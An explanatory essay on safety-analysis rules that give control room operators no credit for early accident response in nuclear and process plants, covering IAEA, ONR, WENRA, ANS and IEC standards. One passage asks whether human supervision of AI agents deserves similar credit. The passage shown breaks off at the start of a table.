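# Design rules that credit no operator action in the first minutes of nuclear and process plant events, and whether AI agents need one

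## How plants respond to accidents and what it means to credit an operator

In the safety analysis of a nuclear power plant, engineers commonly assume that control room operators do nothing useful for a fixed time after an accident begins, often 30 minutes, so automatic equipment has to keep the plant safe during that time. In refineries, chemical works and other process plants, engineers similarly give an operator's response to an alarm little or no weight in their calculations when there is little time between the alarm and the harm. These assumptions limit how far designers may rely on operators when deciding how much equipment to install, and don't mean that engineers expect operators to sit idle in an emergency.

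### A loss of cooling, step by step

About two-thirds of US nuclear power plants are pressurised water reactors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safety Issues with Pressurized Water Reactors* (2008). Pumps push water past the hot fuel and on to steam generators, where it gives up its heat, and high pressure keeps the water from boiling on the way. The *Reactor Concepts Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the equipment in enough detail to trace what happens when a pipe breaks.

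The break is the initiating event, the failure or disturbance that starts an accident sequence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safety standards many countries have adopted, uses the term in its glossary for the start of both rare accidents and mishaps that a plant will probably have at least once in its life, such as a loss of normal electrical power.

The plant's normal control systems respond first. The pressure in the water circuit depends on the pressuriser, a tank that holds steam above water. When water escapes through the break, the pressure drops, and electric heaters in the tank switch on to boil more water into steam and restore the pressure. Another system, which normally keeps the water level in the pressuriser steady, pumps in water to replace what was lost. If the leak is small enough, these responses may be sufficient, leaving the operators to arrange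 a repair.

A bigger leak lowers the pressure faster than the heaters can restore it. A reading leaves its normal range and sets off an alarm, a light or sound that alerts an operator. In a real pipe break, many alarms go off at nearly the same time. If the pressure falls to a preset value, the reactor protection system trips the reactor by dropping control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction. An automatic trip is any shutdown or protective action that instruments start, without a human decision, when a measured value crosses a limit.

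After the trip, fission products keep decaying and, according to the NRC manual, give off enough heat to damage the fuel if nothing removes it. Safety systems are the equipment that shuts the reactor down, removes this heat or limits the consequences of an accident. The IAEA's definition of a safety system includes the sensors and logic that detect the problem, the pumps and valves that respond, and the supplies of power, cooling and lubrication that the pumps need to keep running.

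In this accident the plant relies mainly on emergency core cooling. A signal starts pumps that draw water from a large storage tank and inject it into the reactor. The water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps keep the chain reaction from restarting. How far and how fast the pressure falls depends on the size of the hole, so the plant described in the manual has separate systems for high, intermediate and low pressure. Each system has two pumps, either of which delivers enough water alone. Diesel generators power the pumps if the plant loses normal power. Other tanks need no pump, because compressed nitrogen pushes the water out once the pressure in the circuit has dropped far enough. After a large break, much of this can happen before the operators have had time to read the alarms.

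Then the storage tank runs dry, after 30 to 45 minutes according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The pumps now have to recirculate the spilled water, which has collected in a sump in the basement of the containment building. At some plants, operators make this switch by hand. By this point operators have also had time to work out what broke, and they carry out most of the later steps of cooling the plant down.

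Those steps should end in a safe state, in which people can leave the system alone for a stated time without it causing harm. The IAEA defines this more strictly for reactors, requiring that the chain reaction has stopped and that the plant can stably keep removing heat and confining radioactive material for a long time. Its glossary uses "controlled state" for a plant that is holding steady only long enough to arrange the next step. The difference matters because a reactor still produces decay heat after it trips, and that heat can melt the fuel if it isn't removed.

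### What a safety analysis counts on

The designer has to show by calculation that the emergency pumps are big enough, because no one breaks a pipe in a working reactor to test them. The calculation follows a fairly standard pattern.

The designer chooses a postulated accident that the plant must withstand, which the IAEA calls a design basis accident. Conservative analysis must show that any radioactive release would stay within acceptable limits. There are too many possible initiating events to analyse every variant, so the agency's design requirements, *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), have designers sort them into a limited number of sequences and analyse the cases that bound each group. The designer then assumes further failures. For a broken pipe, the designer might also assume that the plant has lost its outside power supply and that one of its two emergency pumps has failed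 to start. Using unfavourable starting values for quantities such as reactor power, the designer computes temperatures and pressures over time. The design passes for that accident if the hottest fuel stays under its limit.

To credit something means to count its help in this calculation. An analyst who leaves something out is not predicting that it will fail. The analyst in the example credits one emergency pump but not the other, although the other would very probably start. Analysts also commonly leave out the pressuriser heaters, even though the heaters would switch on in the first moments of a real accident.

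The same usage applies to people. A credited action is one that a safety analysis counts on to prevent or limit harm. Operators are free to take uncredited actions, and may well do so, but those actions don't affect the result of the analysis. The no-credit window is the period after an event, or after its alarm, in which the analysis counts on no human action.

This reflects a general order of preference among designers, set out in the IAEA requirements. The first choice is a plant whose inherent characteristics make the event harmless, followed by passive features and systems that are already running, then safety systems that have to start up, and finally people following procedures. The nitrogen-driven tanks in the walk-through are near the top of that order, and switching to the sump is at the bottom when operators do it by hand.

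An assumption about equipment needs evidence just as an assumption about people does. In September 1996 the NRC identified a problem with the sump arrangement that was common to plants of this type. The Union of Concerned Scientists recounts that it involved debris, such as insulation and paint chips, inside the containment building. Analysts had already been crediting the recirculation of spilled water for years. Crew behaviour in the first minutes of a real accident is much harder to sample than a pump's flow, which an engineer can measure on a test stand.

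### May not act, need not act, not counted on

Discussions of the rule often run together three statements that have different consequences.

The no-credit rule does not generally prohibit operators from acting. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explicitly allows an operator who sees trouble coming to start a safety system before the instruments do. If a safety system fails to work when needed, nothing should prevent the operator from trying to restore it, inside or outside the no-credit window. ONR's restriction is narrow. During the window, operators should be unable to switch off or throttle back a safety system that is working correctly while the signal calling for it persists.

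"Operators need not act" is a claim about the plant. It means that in a given accident, with given failures, the fuel will survive the window even if the control room is empty. The claim can hold for one accident but not another. If the designer assumed the loss of one emergency pump and both fail, the accident is outside the design basis, and the operators may have a lot to do in very little time.

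Not counting on operators is a convention for doing the calculation. If a design passes under that convention, operators need not act in the accidents the designer analysed. They may still need to act in other accidents, and the convention does not forbid them to act.

An analysis that credits no operator action assumes the crew does nothing, so it doesn't cover a crew that does the wrong thing, which could be much worse. Where a design relies on manual action, the IAEA requires a separate assessment of how an operator might worsen the accident by misoperating equipment or misdiagnosing the fault. ONR's bar on cancelling a correct safety action addresses the same danger by preventing the crew from taking the most harmful actions. A no-credit window protects the plant against slow operators, but without some such bar it would leave the plant exposed to hasty ones.

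### Why the rule governs equipment more than people

In the UK, ONR's 30-minute period is meant to make designers provide safety systems of adequate size. ONR says the period does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, and that any such estimate would vary with the event and the plant.

A small calculation shows how. Let *W* be the no-credit window, *a* the time that an action takes once the crew begins it, and *L* the latest moment at which the finished action still saves the plant, all counted in minutes from the alarm. The analyst may credit the action only if

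*W* + *a* ≤ *L*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a tank runs dry 25 minutes after the alarm and that changing to another water source by hand takes 5 minutes. If the rule credits no operator action for the first 30 minutes, the analysis assumes the change is complete at 35 minutes, after the tank has run dry, so the design fails. Training the crew to make the change in 2 minutes would only bring this down to 32 minutes, and even an instant change would come too late, at 30. The designer has to alter the equipment instead. If the pumps draw 10 cubic metres a minute, the tank holds 250 cubic metres. A tank of 350 cubic metres would last 35 minutes, and the design would pass even with the 5-minute change. Instruments that make the change automatically would also make the design pass, because it would no longer need credit for an operator action.

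The window is the minimum time the designer must allow for a crew to understand the event and get ready, however skilled the crew is. If the analysis shows that the crew would need longer, ONR has the designer use the longer time.

Anything that must happen inside the window therefore has to start automatically, which requires sensors, logic and actuators that work without a person. Whatever keeps the plant safe also has to last, which requires enough water, enough stored energy or generator fuel, and enough capacity to absorb the heat. ONR's example of adequate sizing is a volume of cooling water large enough that no one has to start anything by hand early in the accident. All of this costs money, and automatic starting can also cause spurious trips, which are automatic shutdowns when there was no real danger.

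ONR justifies shielding the early minutes in particular on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and don't yet know what has happened. The risk of error is then assumed to fall as they get time to think. Evidence could support or contradict this claim about human performance.

### Process plants, and software that takes actions

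A chemical reactor can also lose its cooling. Suppose a reaction in a vessel gives off heat and the flow of cooling water around the vessel drops. The basic control system, which runs the plant from minute to minute, opens the water valve further. If the temperature still climbs, an alarm sounds, and an operator might cut the feed of chemicals or bring in another water supply. If it climbs further, a safety instrumented system (SIS) closes the feed valve. An SIS is a set of sensors, logic and valves or switches, separate from normal control, that brings a process to a safe state. If the pressure still rises, a relief valve opens mechanically and vents the vessel, without a signal or electricity. This sequence closely resembles the nuclear one, and chemicals already in the vessel may likewise keep producing heat after the feed stops. But process engineers usually give each safeguard, including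 the alarm and operator together, a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when needed. A nuclear analyst would often give the alarm and operator no credit.

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing a series of actions and carrying them out with software tools. Each action on an outside system, such as running a command or sending a message, is a tool call. A person usually supervises the agent by approving certain tool calls before they run, reading a log of calls, or waiting for an alert and stopping the agent if something looks wrong. When a company argues that its agent is safe because a person will notice a bad action and step in, it is crediting an operator in the same sense that a nuclear analyst does.

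It is harder to say whether the company should have that credit, and plant practice could support either answer. ONR allows that a crane driver might get credit for reacting in well under 30 minutes, because the driver is already doing the task, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right response is always to stop the crane. A supervisor with one agent on the screen and a stop button might be in a similar position. A supervisor who gets an alert about one of many agents, and has to work out what it has been doing and whether stopping it halfway would make things better or worse, seems closer to a reactor crew dealing with a broken pipe. What evidence are the plant rules based on, and does it apply to people who supervise AI agents?

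## What nuclear standards and regulators require in the first half hour

Regulators and standards bodies have written several versions of the 30-minute rule. These versions differ in when the period starts, how far a designer may argue for less time, and whether the period is 30 minutes, so the same design can pass under one version and fail under another.

### From a principle to a number

The most general version of the rule is in the IAEA's design requirements, which ONR quotes at length in its guide for inspectors. If an event calls for prompt and reliable action, paragraph 5.11 requires the designer to make that action automatic. If it doesn't, paragraph 5.12 lets the designer rely on operators, provided that the time between detecting the event and the required action is "sufficiently long" and that the plant has procedures for the action. Under paragraph 5.13, the operators must also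 have instruments good enough to diagnose the state of the plant and controls for bringing it manually to a stable shutdown. These paragraphs don't specify how long is sufficient.

The IAEA gives specific times in a lower-level guide, *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which covers the conservative calculations that a design has to pass. Under paragraph 7.37, the analysis can't credit operators with diagnosing the event or starting to act on it until a conservatively chosen time has passed. The guide gives 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant as examples, but the analyst still has to justify and validate the timing for the particular reactor. A designer with good evidence for a shorter time could arguably comply.

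Even after the window, the analyst can credit an operator action under paragraph 7.38 only by showing that the crew could carry it out in that accident, given the written procedures, their training, the conditions where they would be working and the information available to them.

Conservative analyses assume that one component fails at the worst moment, on top of whatever started the accident. The IAEA guide notes that in some countries, analysts may count an operator's mistake during the recovery as that one failure. This partly covers crews who do the wrong thing, but only in the actions that the analysis credits, which come after the window.

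### When the clock starts

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) publishes reference levels, a common set of expectations for existing reactors, which are firmer than the IAEA's examples. Under level E9.3 of WENRA (2021), safety functions must start and run automatically or by passive means, so that no operator action is necessary within 30 minutes of the initiating event. A design may still need an earlier action, but the designer must justify it. According to a footnote, the action must have clear written procedures that crews regularly practise in a full-scope simulator, which is a copy of the control room connected to a computer model of the plant. WENRA separately expects every control room operator to spend at least five days a year in such a simulator, so crews should have time for this practice.

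The UK version consists of two principles and two supporting paragraphs, which ONR explains in its guide. Principle ESS.8 covers faults that develop quickly, typically in under 30 minutes. Safety systems for these faults should start automatically and then work without human action. Principle ESS.9 covers safety systems that will eventually need human support. The designer should demonstrate that they can run unaided for long enough, which is approximately 30 minutes according to paragraph 405. Paragraph 404 covers what operators may do in the meantime.

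ONR identifies two differences from the European text. WENRA wrote for reactors, while the UK principles also cover other nuclear facilities. The other difference is the clock. WENRA counts from the initiating event, and ONR counts from the moment when the instruments tell the operator that the plant needs its safety system. (Read literally, paragraph 405 starts the clock when the safety system starts. ONR settles on the indication to the operator in an appendix.)

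For many events the two moments nearly coincide, as ONR points out, so the difference hardly matters, but it does matter for faults that stay hidden for a while. If a slow leak begins at minute 0 and triggers no alarm until minute 20, WENRA's clock would let the analysis count on the crew from minute 30, only 10 minutes after they learned of the problem. On ONR's clock, the analysis could not count on them before minute 50. The UK clock never starts earlier than the European one, because an alarm can't come before the event that causes it. It also fits the purpose better, because the window exists to give people time to think, and they can't think about a leak they don't know about. However, WENRA's footnote says that staff must have enough time to understand the situation, so a regulator might reject the 10 minutes in this example anyway.

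ONR similarly diverges from the IAEA on actions outside the control room, where it has not adopted the IAEA's 60 minutes. For a job such as operating a valve, the UK analyst allows at least 30 minutes for the control room to detect and diagnose the fault, then adds the time to give the order, travel and do the work. If the order takes 5 minutes and the walk takes 10, the worker reaches the valve 45 minutes after the alarm, earlier than the IAEA's example would allow. If the worker has to put on breathing apparatus and go around a contaminated area, so that the trip takes 40 minutes, the total is 75 minutes. ONR accepts 60 minutes as a possible starting point early in a design, but warns that it may prove too short even on a realistic estimate.

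### The UK timeline with numbers in it

ONR sets out a timeline for accidents in which the designer wants to credit a manual action. The example below follows ONR's steps but uses invented figures.

At minute 0 the plant reaches a condition that requires a safety system. The instruments take a minute to detect this and sound the alarm, so the operators' time is counted from minute 1. The designer estimates from task analysis and simulator trials that by minute 12 the operators will have noticed the alarm, worked out what is wrong and decided what to do. ONR wants this estimate to be conservative. It should include time for operators to finish what they were doing and orient themselves among the other alarms.

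The analysis still can't credit any action at minute 12. The earliest credited action starts at minute 31, which is 30 minutes after the alarm. If the action takes five minutes, the analysis assumes it is finished at minute 36.

Meanwhile, other engineers calculate from the physics of the plant the latest minute at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe condition. If that deadline is minute 50, the designer can credit the crew's action, with 14 minutes to spare. If it is minute 25, the designer cannot credit the action, even though by the designer's own estimate the crew would finish at minute 17, eight minutes before the deadline. The designer must then either make the function automatic or enlarge the system until the deadline falls after minute 36.

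The 19 minutes between estimated readiness and credited action are a margin, and ONR tells its inspectors to ask whether it is big enough to cover errors in the estimate. The margin shrinks when a fault is hard to diagnose. If the designer thinks the crew would need until minute 40 to be ready, ONR starts the credited action at minute 40 and the analysis assumes it is finished by minute 45, which leaves no margin for error in the estimate. The fixed window protects the plant best against optimism about ordinary faults. For the most confusing faults, protection depends on the quality of the human factors work, so ONR also recommends testing whether a modest delay would suddenly put the plant in a much worse state.

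The 30 minutes apply once per accident. If the situation changes and a second task arises, the designer has to show that operators have enough time for it, but doesn't add another half hour.

### A number chosen before there is a crew to time

ONR's 30-minute figure can determine the size of a tank, although it isn't based on a systematic analysis of operators' needs. Such an analysis would need details that don't exist when engineers choose the tank. The control room has no final layout, nobody has written the procedures, and there is no crew to put in a simulator. ONR advises designers to begin with conservative assumptions, test them as the design matures, and change the design if the assumptions turn out to be too generous.

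This supports having a fixed number, but not choosing 30 minutes over 20 or 45. ONR's premise that people are most likely to err just after an event begins also supports a window of some length, but it doesn't show how fast the risk of error falls. The US industry tried to improve on this by deriving its time windows from data.

### The American standard, where the time depends on the event

The American Nuclear Society (ANS) is a professional body that writes standards for the nuclear industry. Its *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), the first edition of ANSI/ANS-58.8, required an operator action to pass time tests before a designer could take credit for it. If the action failed, the designer had to provide automatic protection or redesign the system. The purpose is very close to that of the UK rule, but the designer determines the number of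 minutes differently.

The method adds two intervals. The diagnosis interval runs from the alarm until the crew has decided which event-specific steps to take, and its length depends on how often the event is expected to occur. The action interval grows with the number of separate manipulations, such as turning a valve or throwing a switch. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the values from the 1994 edition. In the table, *n* is the number of manipulations, and the last two columns give the total time.

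| Event class | Expected frequency per reactor | Diagnosis | Carrying out the action | Total for *n* = 1 | Total for *n* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately frequent | At least once in 10 years | 5 min | 1 + *n* min | 7 min | 11 min |
| Infrequent | Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 min | 3 + *n* min | 14 min | 18 min |
| Limiting fault | Once in 100 to a million years | 20 min | 5 + *n* min | 26 min | 30 min |

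According to Lee and colleagues, the values come from simulator measurements made in 1984 and pooled across various pressurised water reactors, and they are set at a 95 per cent probability level rather than at the average. So the standard has a kind of empirical basis that ONR doesn't claim for its 30 minutes. Longer times for rarer events also make sense, since a crew will have had less practice with those events.

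Under these American values, the result for the UK example depends on how the analyst classifies the event, and analysts don't always agree about that. The alarm still comes at minute 1, the plant can wait until minute 25, and the action consists of two manipulations. If the event counts as infrequent, diagnosis takes 10 minutes and the action takes 5, so the crew finishes at minute 16 and the action counts. If it counts as a limiting fault, the crew finishes at minute 28, which is too late, and the designer has to automate the action. Under the UK rule the action fails in both cases.

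Lee and colleagues, who worked for the Korean plant designer KEPCO E&C, found such a disagreement over a break in the letdown line, a pipe that continuously drains some coolant from the reactor circuit for treatment. A series of Korean reactors is based on an American plant, whose analysts classed the break as infrequent, and the NRC allowed them to credit operator action after 10 minutes. For three pairs of the Korean reactors, analysts classed the same break as moderately frequent. Under the American standard, that classification should have led to a shorter time. But Korean licensing analyses of accidents other than major losses of coolant assume that operators start to act at 30 minutes whatever the category, so in the Korean analysis the pipe leaked for three times as long.

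According to the paper, the uniform 30 minutes is over-conservative for moderately frequent and infrequent events. Every extra minute of assumed inaction worsens the calculated consequences and reduces the margin to the acceptance limit, even though the plant is unchanged. The paper proposes 7, 14 and 26 minutes for events that need a single action. It describes these as times at which the action could start, but by its own definitions the second interval runs until the action is complete. Taken literally, the proposal is therefore somewhat stricter than the American standard.

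How far this counts against the 30-minute rule depends on what the rule is for. As a prediction of when Korean crews would close the valve, 30 minutes is very likely too long. If the rule is meant to make designers install enough equipment, it does so by using up calculated margin. The Korean objection is stronger as a complaint about cost, or about existing plants, where the equipment is already in place and a pessimistic assumption may only make the paperwork harder. The paper contains no new measurements, and it calls for verification that the American values suit Korean plants before anybody applies them. It also says that clearer alarm procedures would be necessary to shorten the times.

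The US regulator never turned any of these values into a general requirement. A proposal to do so, recorded in the NRC's *Item B-17*, dates from 1978, when existing plants relied on operators to respond to certain events and, at some plants, to switch the emergency pumps to the sump by hand. In 1991 *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a General Electric conference paper, described a working group that was checking the 1984 time tests against newer industry data, and reported that the NRC hoped to use the revised standard to resolve the issue. Instead, after a cost-benefit study, the agency closed the matter in 2000 with no new requirements. The staff concluded that better training, plant-specific simulators, emergency procedures organised by symptom and a programme of plant-by-plant examinations had dealt with the concern. Most of these measures improve the crew's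 performance, rather than the equipment as the UK rule leads designers to do.

The standard has meanwhile changed character. Under ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), an action still had to meet time requirements to receive credit in the safety analysis. The contents list includes a heading for the use of performance data under exceptions, so plants could probably use their own measurements in some way. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed in 2024), drops "design" from the title. Its stated scope is to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time requirements for manual actions that have a time limit. This reads more like a programme for managing actions that operating plants already depend on than a test for deciding whether to automate them.

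### What the crew may do during the window

ONR lets operators start a safety system early or revive a failed one. It also accepts that a company may want them to act early for commercial reasons, such as limiting an expensive shutdown, provided the company shows that their actions can't undo what a correctly working safety system has done.

If a designer claims that early operator action will support a safety system, ONR considers it particularly important that operators get direct confirmation of whether the system has been called on, whether it has worked properly, and whether conditions have exceeded what it can handle. Without this information, operators can't tell whether to help the system or leave it alone.

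Paragraph 404 bars operators from cancelling a correct safety action. ONR counts the action as correct while a protection signal still demands it and the system is responding, whatever the operators believe about the state of the plant. If people are most likely to misread the plant in the first minutes, even a confident judgement that the pumps are no longer needed is least reliable then, and stopping them removes the one thing the analysis depended on. Starting a pump unnecessarily will usually do less damage than stopping one that the core needs.

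A faulty sensor can trigger a safety system needlessly, and on a literal reading of the bar, operators could not override it until the signal cleared or the window ended. WENRA's level E10.9 is worded more softly. It requires designers to minimise the likelihood that operators could defeat the protection system in normal operation and in foreseeable disturbances, and it forbids a protection system that would prevent operators from taking correct actions in a design basis accident. Both regulators face the same trade-off, because a design that blocks mistaken operator actions can also block correct ones.

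### When less than 30 minutes is acceptable

ONR calls its principles general, but it strongly expects new facilities to meet them as far as reasonably practicable. Many older plants were built before the rule applied to them, so ONR considers their early operator actions case by case. The company must first explain why it can't reasonably automate the function, then show that the action is feasible. ONR looks for an alarm that operators can't easily miss or misunderstand, a simple and familiar action with clear instructions, feedback that the action has worked, and regular training. It wants the training to focus on the decision itself, because operators may hesitate over a step that they almost never take and that could cost the company a lot of money.

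The crane driver falls under a different exception, for people working out in the plant who discover a fault themselves. They generally get 30 minutes too, but a company can argue that this is excessive if the operator is already directly involved in the task, gets a clear and unambiguous signal, has little or nothing to decide, faces no competing demands, needs to do only something simple, has all the necessary information and equipment to hand, and can see whether the action worked. The crane driver fits this description well. ONR says these circumstances might support such an argument and doesn't state that all seven must hold, but each one removes some of the work the 30 minutes are meant to cover.

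Operators can make a similar case for a whole facility. The international texts were written with reactor control rooms in mind, where many different faults can look alike at first. If a nuclear facility is simpler or can fail in only a few ways, its operator may argue, with clear arguments, that the window has limited value. At some nuclear chemical plants, evacuation is the main protection for people on site, and ONR accepts a safety case that claims it in under 30 minutes if suitable analysis supports the claim.

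More time also doesn't guarantee that operators will perform well. ONR reminds inspectors that performance never depends on time alone, and that time may matter less than the difficulty of the task, the design of the displays, the procedures or the training. A company that satisfies the 30-minute rule therefore still has to show that its operators can do what it claims.

### Analyses that credit operators earlier

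The no-credit window applies to one type of calculation, and the same event can also be analyzed without it. The IAEA asks for two analyses of the disturbances that a plant is likely to experience during its life. They can credit operators differently without assuming that the crew behaves differently. The realistic analysis checks whether the normal control systems can handle the disturbance without a reactor trip, and it credits planned operator actions at realistic times. The conservative analysis must show that the safety systems alone can cope in the short term, with operators helping only in the long term.

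Probabilistic analysis, which estimates how often accidents will happen, also uses realistic assumptions, and ONR imposes no 30-minute wait there. In the worked timeline, the probabilistic analyst would use the estimated readiness at minute 12, together with some chance that the crew fails. The assumptions differ because the calculations have different purposes. A designer sizing a tank can be pessimistic, because the error only makes the tank bigger. But if an analyst comparing the risks from a hundred faults is pessimistic only about operators, the faults that involve operators will look worse relative to the rest, and money may be spent on the wrong ones.

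Analysts use realistic assumptions for severe accidents for another reason. In these accidents, which are beyond the design basis, the fuel melts, usually because several safeguards have failed. The automatic systems meant to protect the plant for the first half hour may have failed too, so an analysis that also left out the operators could have no response left to analyze. The IAEA allows best-estimate assumptions about operator actions here, but encourages analysts to keep some conservative ones where practicable. It notes that some countries apply a similar delay to equipment, giving no credit for portable pumps and generators until, for example, 8 hours have passed if the equipment is on the site, or 72 hours if it has to come from elsewhere.

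ONR lifts the 30-minute expectation for severe accidents too, but asks inspectors to treat claims of early action with "considerable caution". Operators have met such conditions only in emergency exercises and perhaps in a few simulator sessions, where the models represent the conditions poorly. ONR is thus relaxing the restriction on crediting operators in the accidents where it trusts the evidence about them least, because the plant may have nobody else to depend on. If the company can't substantiate its claims, ONR expects it to change the design, change how it runs the plant, or scale the claims back.

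### Windows of three days, and reactors without a crew on site

Some newer reactors have passive safety systems, which cool the fuel in an emergency through gravity, natural circulation and stored pressure, without pumps or diesel generators. For these plants, the period in which no operator action is credited grows from half an hour to three days. Under a draft revision of the accident analysis chapter in NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2023), reviewers confirm that a passive design can reach a safe and stable condition and stay there for at least 72 hours, with no operator action and no electricity from sources outside the safety systems. A footnote adds that an applicant should not credit operator actions in this part of the safety analysis. The plan is guidance for NRC staff, and an applicant may propose another way to meet the regulations.

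The applicant must also extend the calculation beyond the 72 hours and show that every important quantity is moving in a favourable direction by the end of that period. The site must be able to sustain the plant through any design basis event for seven days with the equipment and supplies it already has. NRC staff consider operator actions after the third day in a separate part of the review.

A three-day window largely settles the argument about how fast people can diagnose a fault, because a crew can work out what broke in that time and help can arrive from elsewhere. The designer instead has to prove that the water will last, that it will flow without a pump, and that the heat has somewhere to go.

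In May 2026 the NRC proposed Part 57, a licensing framework that anticipates reactors with no crew on site. It covers microreactors (very small reactors) and other reactors with similar risks. The agency's summary is mostly about faster licensing. The agency projects licensing in as little as 6 to 12 months and savings of at least $3.76 billion, chiefly from fewer exemption requests and quicker reviews. The listed features include approval for whole fleets of identical reactors and alternative standards for "novel reactor operation". The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists support for autonomous operation among the main departures from traditional licensing, and Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a fleet of reactors instead of a single unit.

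An operator who watches many reactors remotely is hard to credit with action in the first minutes of an accident at any one of them. A designer would presumably have to extend the no-credit window to the end of the accident, or show that the worst accident is tolerable even if nobody intervenes. The proposal seems to allow the second approach, since Power Magazine describes an option to analyse a single worst-case accident instead of a wide range of events. The NRC had not decided how to treat remote supervision when it published the proposal. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026) reports that the agency asked the public specific questions about several subjects, including remote and autonomous operation, with answers due by 15 June.

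## How process plants divide work between alarms and automatic shutdown

Engineers at process plants decide for each alarm whether to credit the operator's response, because some chemical processes run away in seconds and others drift for most of a day. Process plants therefore have no single period like the nuclear half hour.

### What a response has to satisfy before it counts

Process engineers call a safeguard an independent protection layer (IPL) if it works regardless of what caused the initiating failure and whether the other safeguards work. A person can be an IPL, and *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) sets out the conditions, drawing on industry guidelines from 2015.

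The operator's response has to be independent, meaning that no single failure can disable both it and another layer. If an operator's mistake started the event, the analyst can't count on the same operator to correct it, because the fatigue or faulty instructions that caused the first mistake may still be present. An alarm generally can't count either if it comes through the basic control system and the analyst already counts that system as a layer.

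The response also has to be specific to the hazard. The alarm should lead to a particular action that works in the plant's current mode, such as startup or normal running, and that the person is physically able to perform. Some valves, for example, are hard to close by hand. The site must test the response, usually with drills, and keep and audit the results. Finally, the operator has to respond fast enough.

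Plants prepare a troubleshooting guide for each of these alarms, covering what to do immediately, how to tell whether the alarm is real, and how to find and fix the cause. But in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, Bridges (2017) warns that operators will often have no time to look anything up, so they need to practice the response until it is second nature.

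### Two standards and a dividing line at ten

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two standards that matter most here. IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), covers alarms, and IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems.

*Final element failure alarms* (Kemble, 2022) quotes IEC 62682's definition of an alarm as a signal of something abnormal "requiring a timely response". A signal is therefore not a valid alarm if the operator can do nothing useful in the time left. According to Kemble, the standard has extra requirements for "highly managed" alarms, which protect life. The site must test them before use and periodically afterwards, train operators formally before they take responsibility for them, and arrange a substitute if one is out of service for more than a shift.

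IEC 61511 allows an operator to take the place of the automatic logic in a safety instrumented system. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) reports that, under the second edition, a company should carry out a human reliability analysis, a structured estimate of human error probability, if it credits an operator action with cutting risk by more than a factor of 10.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates hazardous sites, draws its line in the same place. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* has one class for alarm functions that reduce the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to 10, which corresponds to a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 or worse. HSE expects the site to treat these as highly managed alarms. If the site claims a larger reduction, HSE classifies the whole chain, from the sensor through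 the operator to the valve, as a safety instrumented system subject to IEC 61511. This threshold fits the scope of IEC 61511, which, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, doesn't apply below safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1), the lowest of four grades of reliability, each ten times as demanding as the one before.

The stricter class places heavy demands on both the alarm and the operator. HSE cites EEMUA 191, guidance from a UK association of equipment users, under which a safety-related alarm should be separate from the normal control system, stand out from other alarms, have the highest priority and stay on view while active. The written response should be simple, obvious and always the same. HSE suggests that these measures might reduce the operator's probability of failure on demand to 0.01, but 0.1 is typical in a well-designed system. The sensor and alarm can also fail. If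 they fail on 5 demands in 1,000 and the operator fails on 10 in 1,000, the whole chain fails on about 15 in 1,000, which misses a target of 0.01.

Companies disagree about how much risk reduction to claim for alarms. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), which presented a survey of over 200 safety practitioners worldwide, reported that some companies give alarms no credit and others allow a hundredfold reduction in risk. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, by Stack and Delanoy at Dow Chemical, described a tool for judging in about 15 minutes whether a tenfold credit is reasonable. The tool can indicate that a larger credit might be possible, but a hundredfold credit is outside its scope.

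The hundredfold claim, that operators fail no more than one time in 100, is very hard to back up. To show it with 95 per cent confidence, a site needs about 300 drills in a row without a failure, all on similar tasks and under realistic conditions. Showing that operators fail no more than one time in 10 takes about 29. Few sites will run 300 drills, so the hundredfold claim usually has to rest on a model or on somebody's judgement.

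### How much time is enough

Process safety time is the time from the start of a dangerous deviation to the harmful event if nothing intervenes. It depends only on the process, so training operators doesn't change it.

Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it by dividing a distance by a speed:

process safety time = (value at which harm occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change

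Akintoye and Harrow applied this to a column that separates chemicals in a para-xylene plant. In one scenario, a refrigerant valve closes and the temperature at a compressor outlet climbs from its normal 62°C. The alarm sounds at 80°C and the equipment limit is 120°C, so at an invented rate of 5°C a minute, the operator would have 8 minutes. Real rates change as an event develops, so they checked their estimates in a simulation of the unit. In two more scenarios, pressure built up in the column and liquid drained from its base. In all three, the operator had well under the 20 to 30 minutes that, they report, EEMUA 191 recommends as the minimum for a safety alarm. The alarms therefore could not be credited as protection layers, though they could still be useful as ordinary alarms.

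As in the nuclear rules, it matters when the clock starts. Akintoye and Harrow measure process safety time from when the reading reaches the alarm setting. The definition in IEC 61511, as Primatech gives it, starts at the failure itself. If a valve sticks at minute 0, the alarm sounds at minute 8 and the vessel would burst at minute 20, the process safety time is 20 minutes by the standard and 12 by Akintoye and Harrow's method. An operator who relies on the alarm can use only the last 12 minutes.

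Bridges and colleagues use a maximum allowable response time, a shorter period within the process safety time in which the operator must diagnose the problem, act and get out of harm's way. They usually want this period to be at most half the process safety time. They also set a minimum, because they don't think a person can be relied on if the period is too short.

| Source of the rule | Where the operator acts | Time the operator must have | Process safety time this implies |
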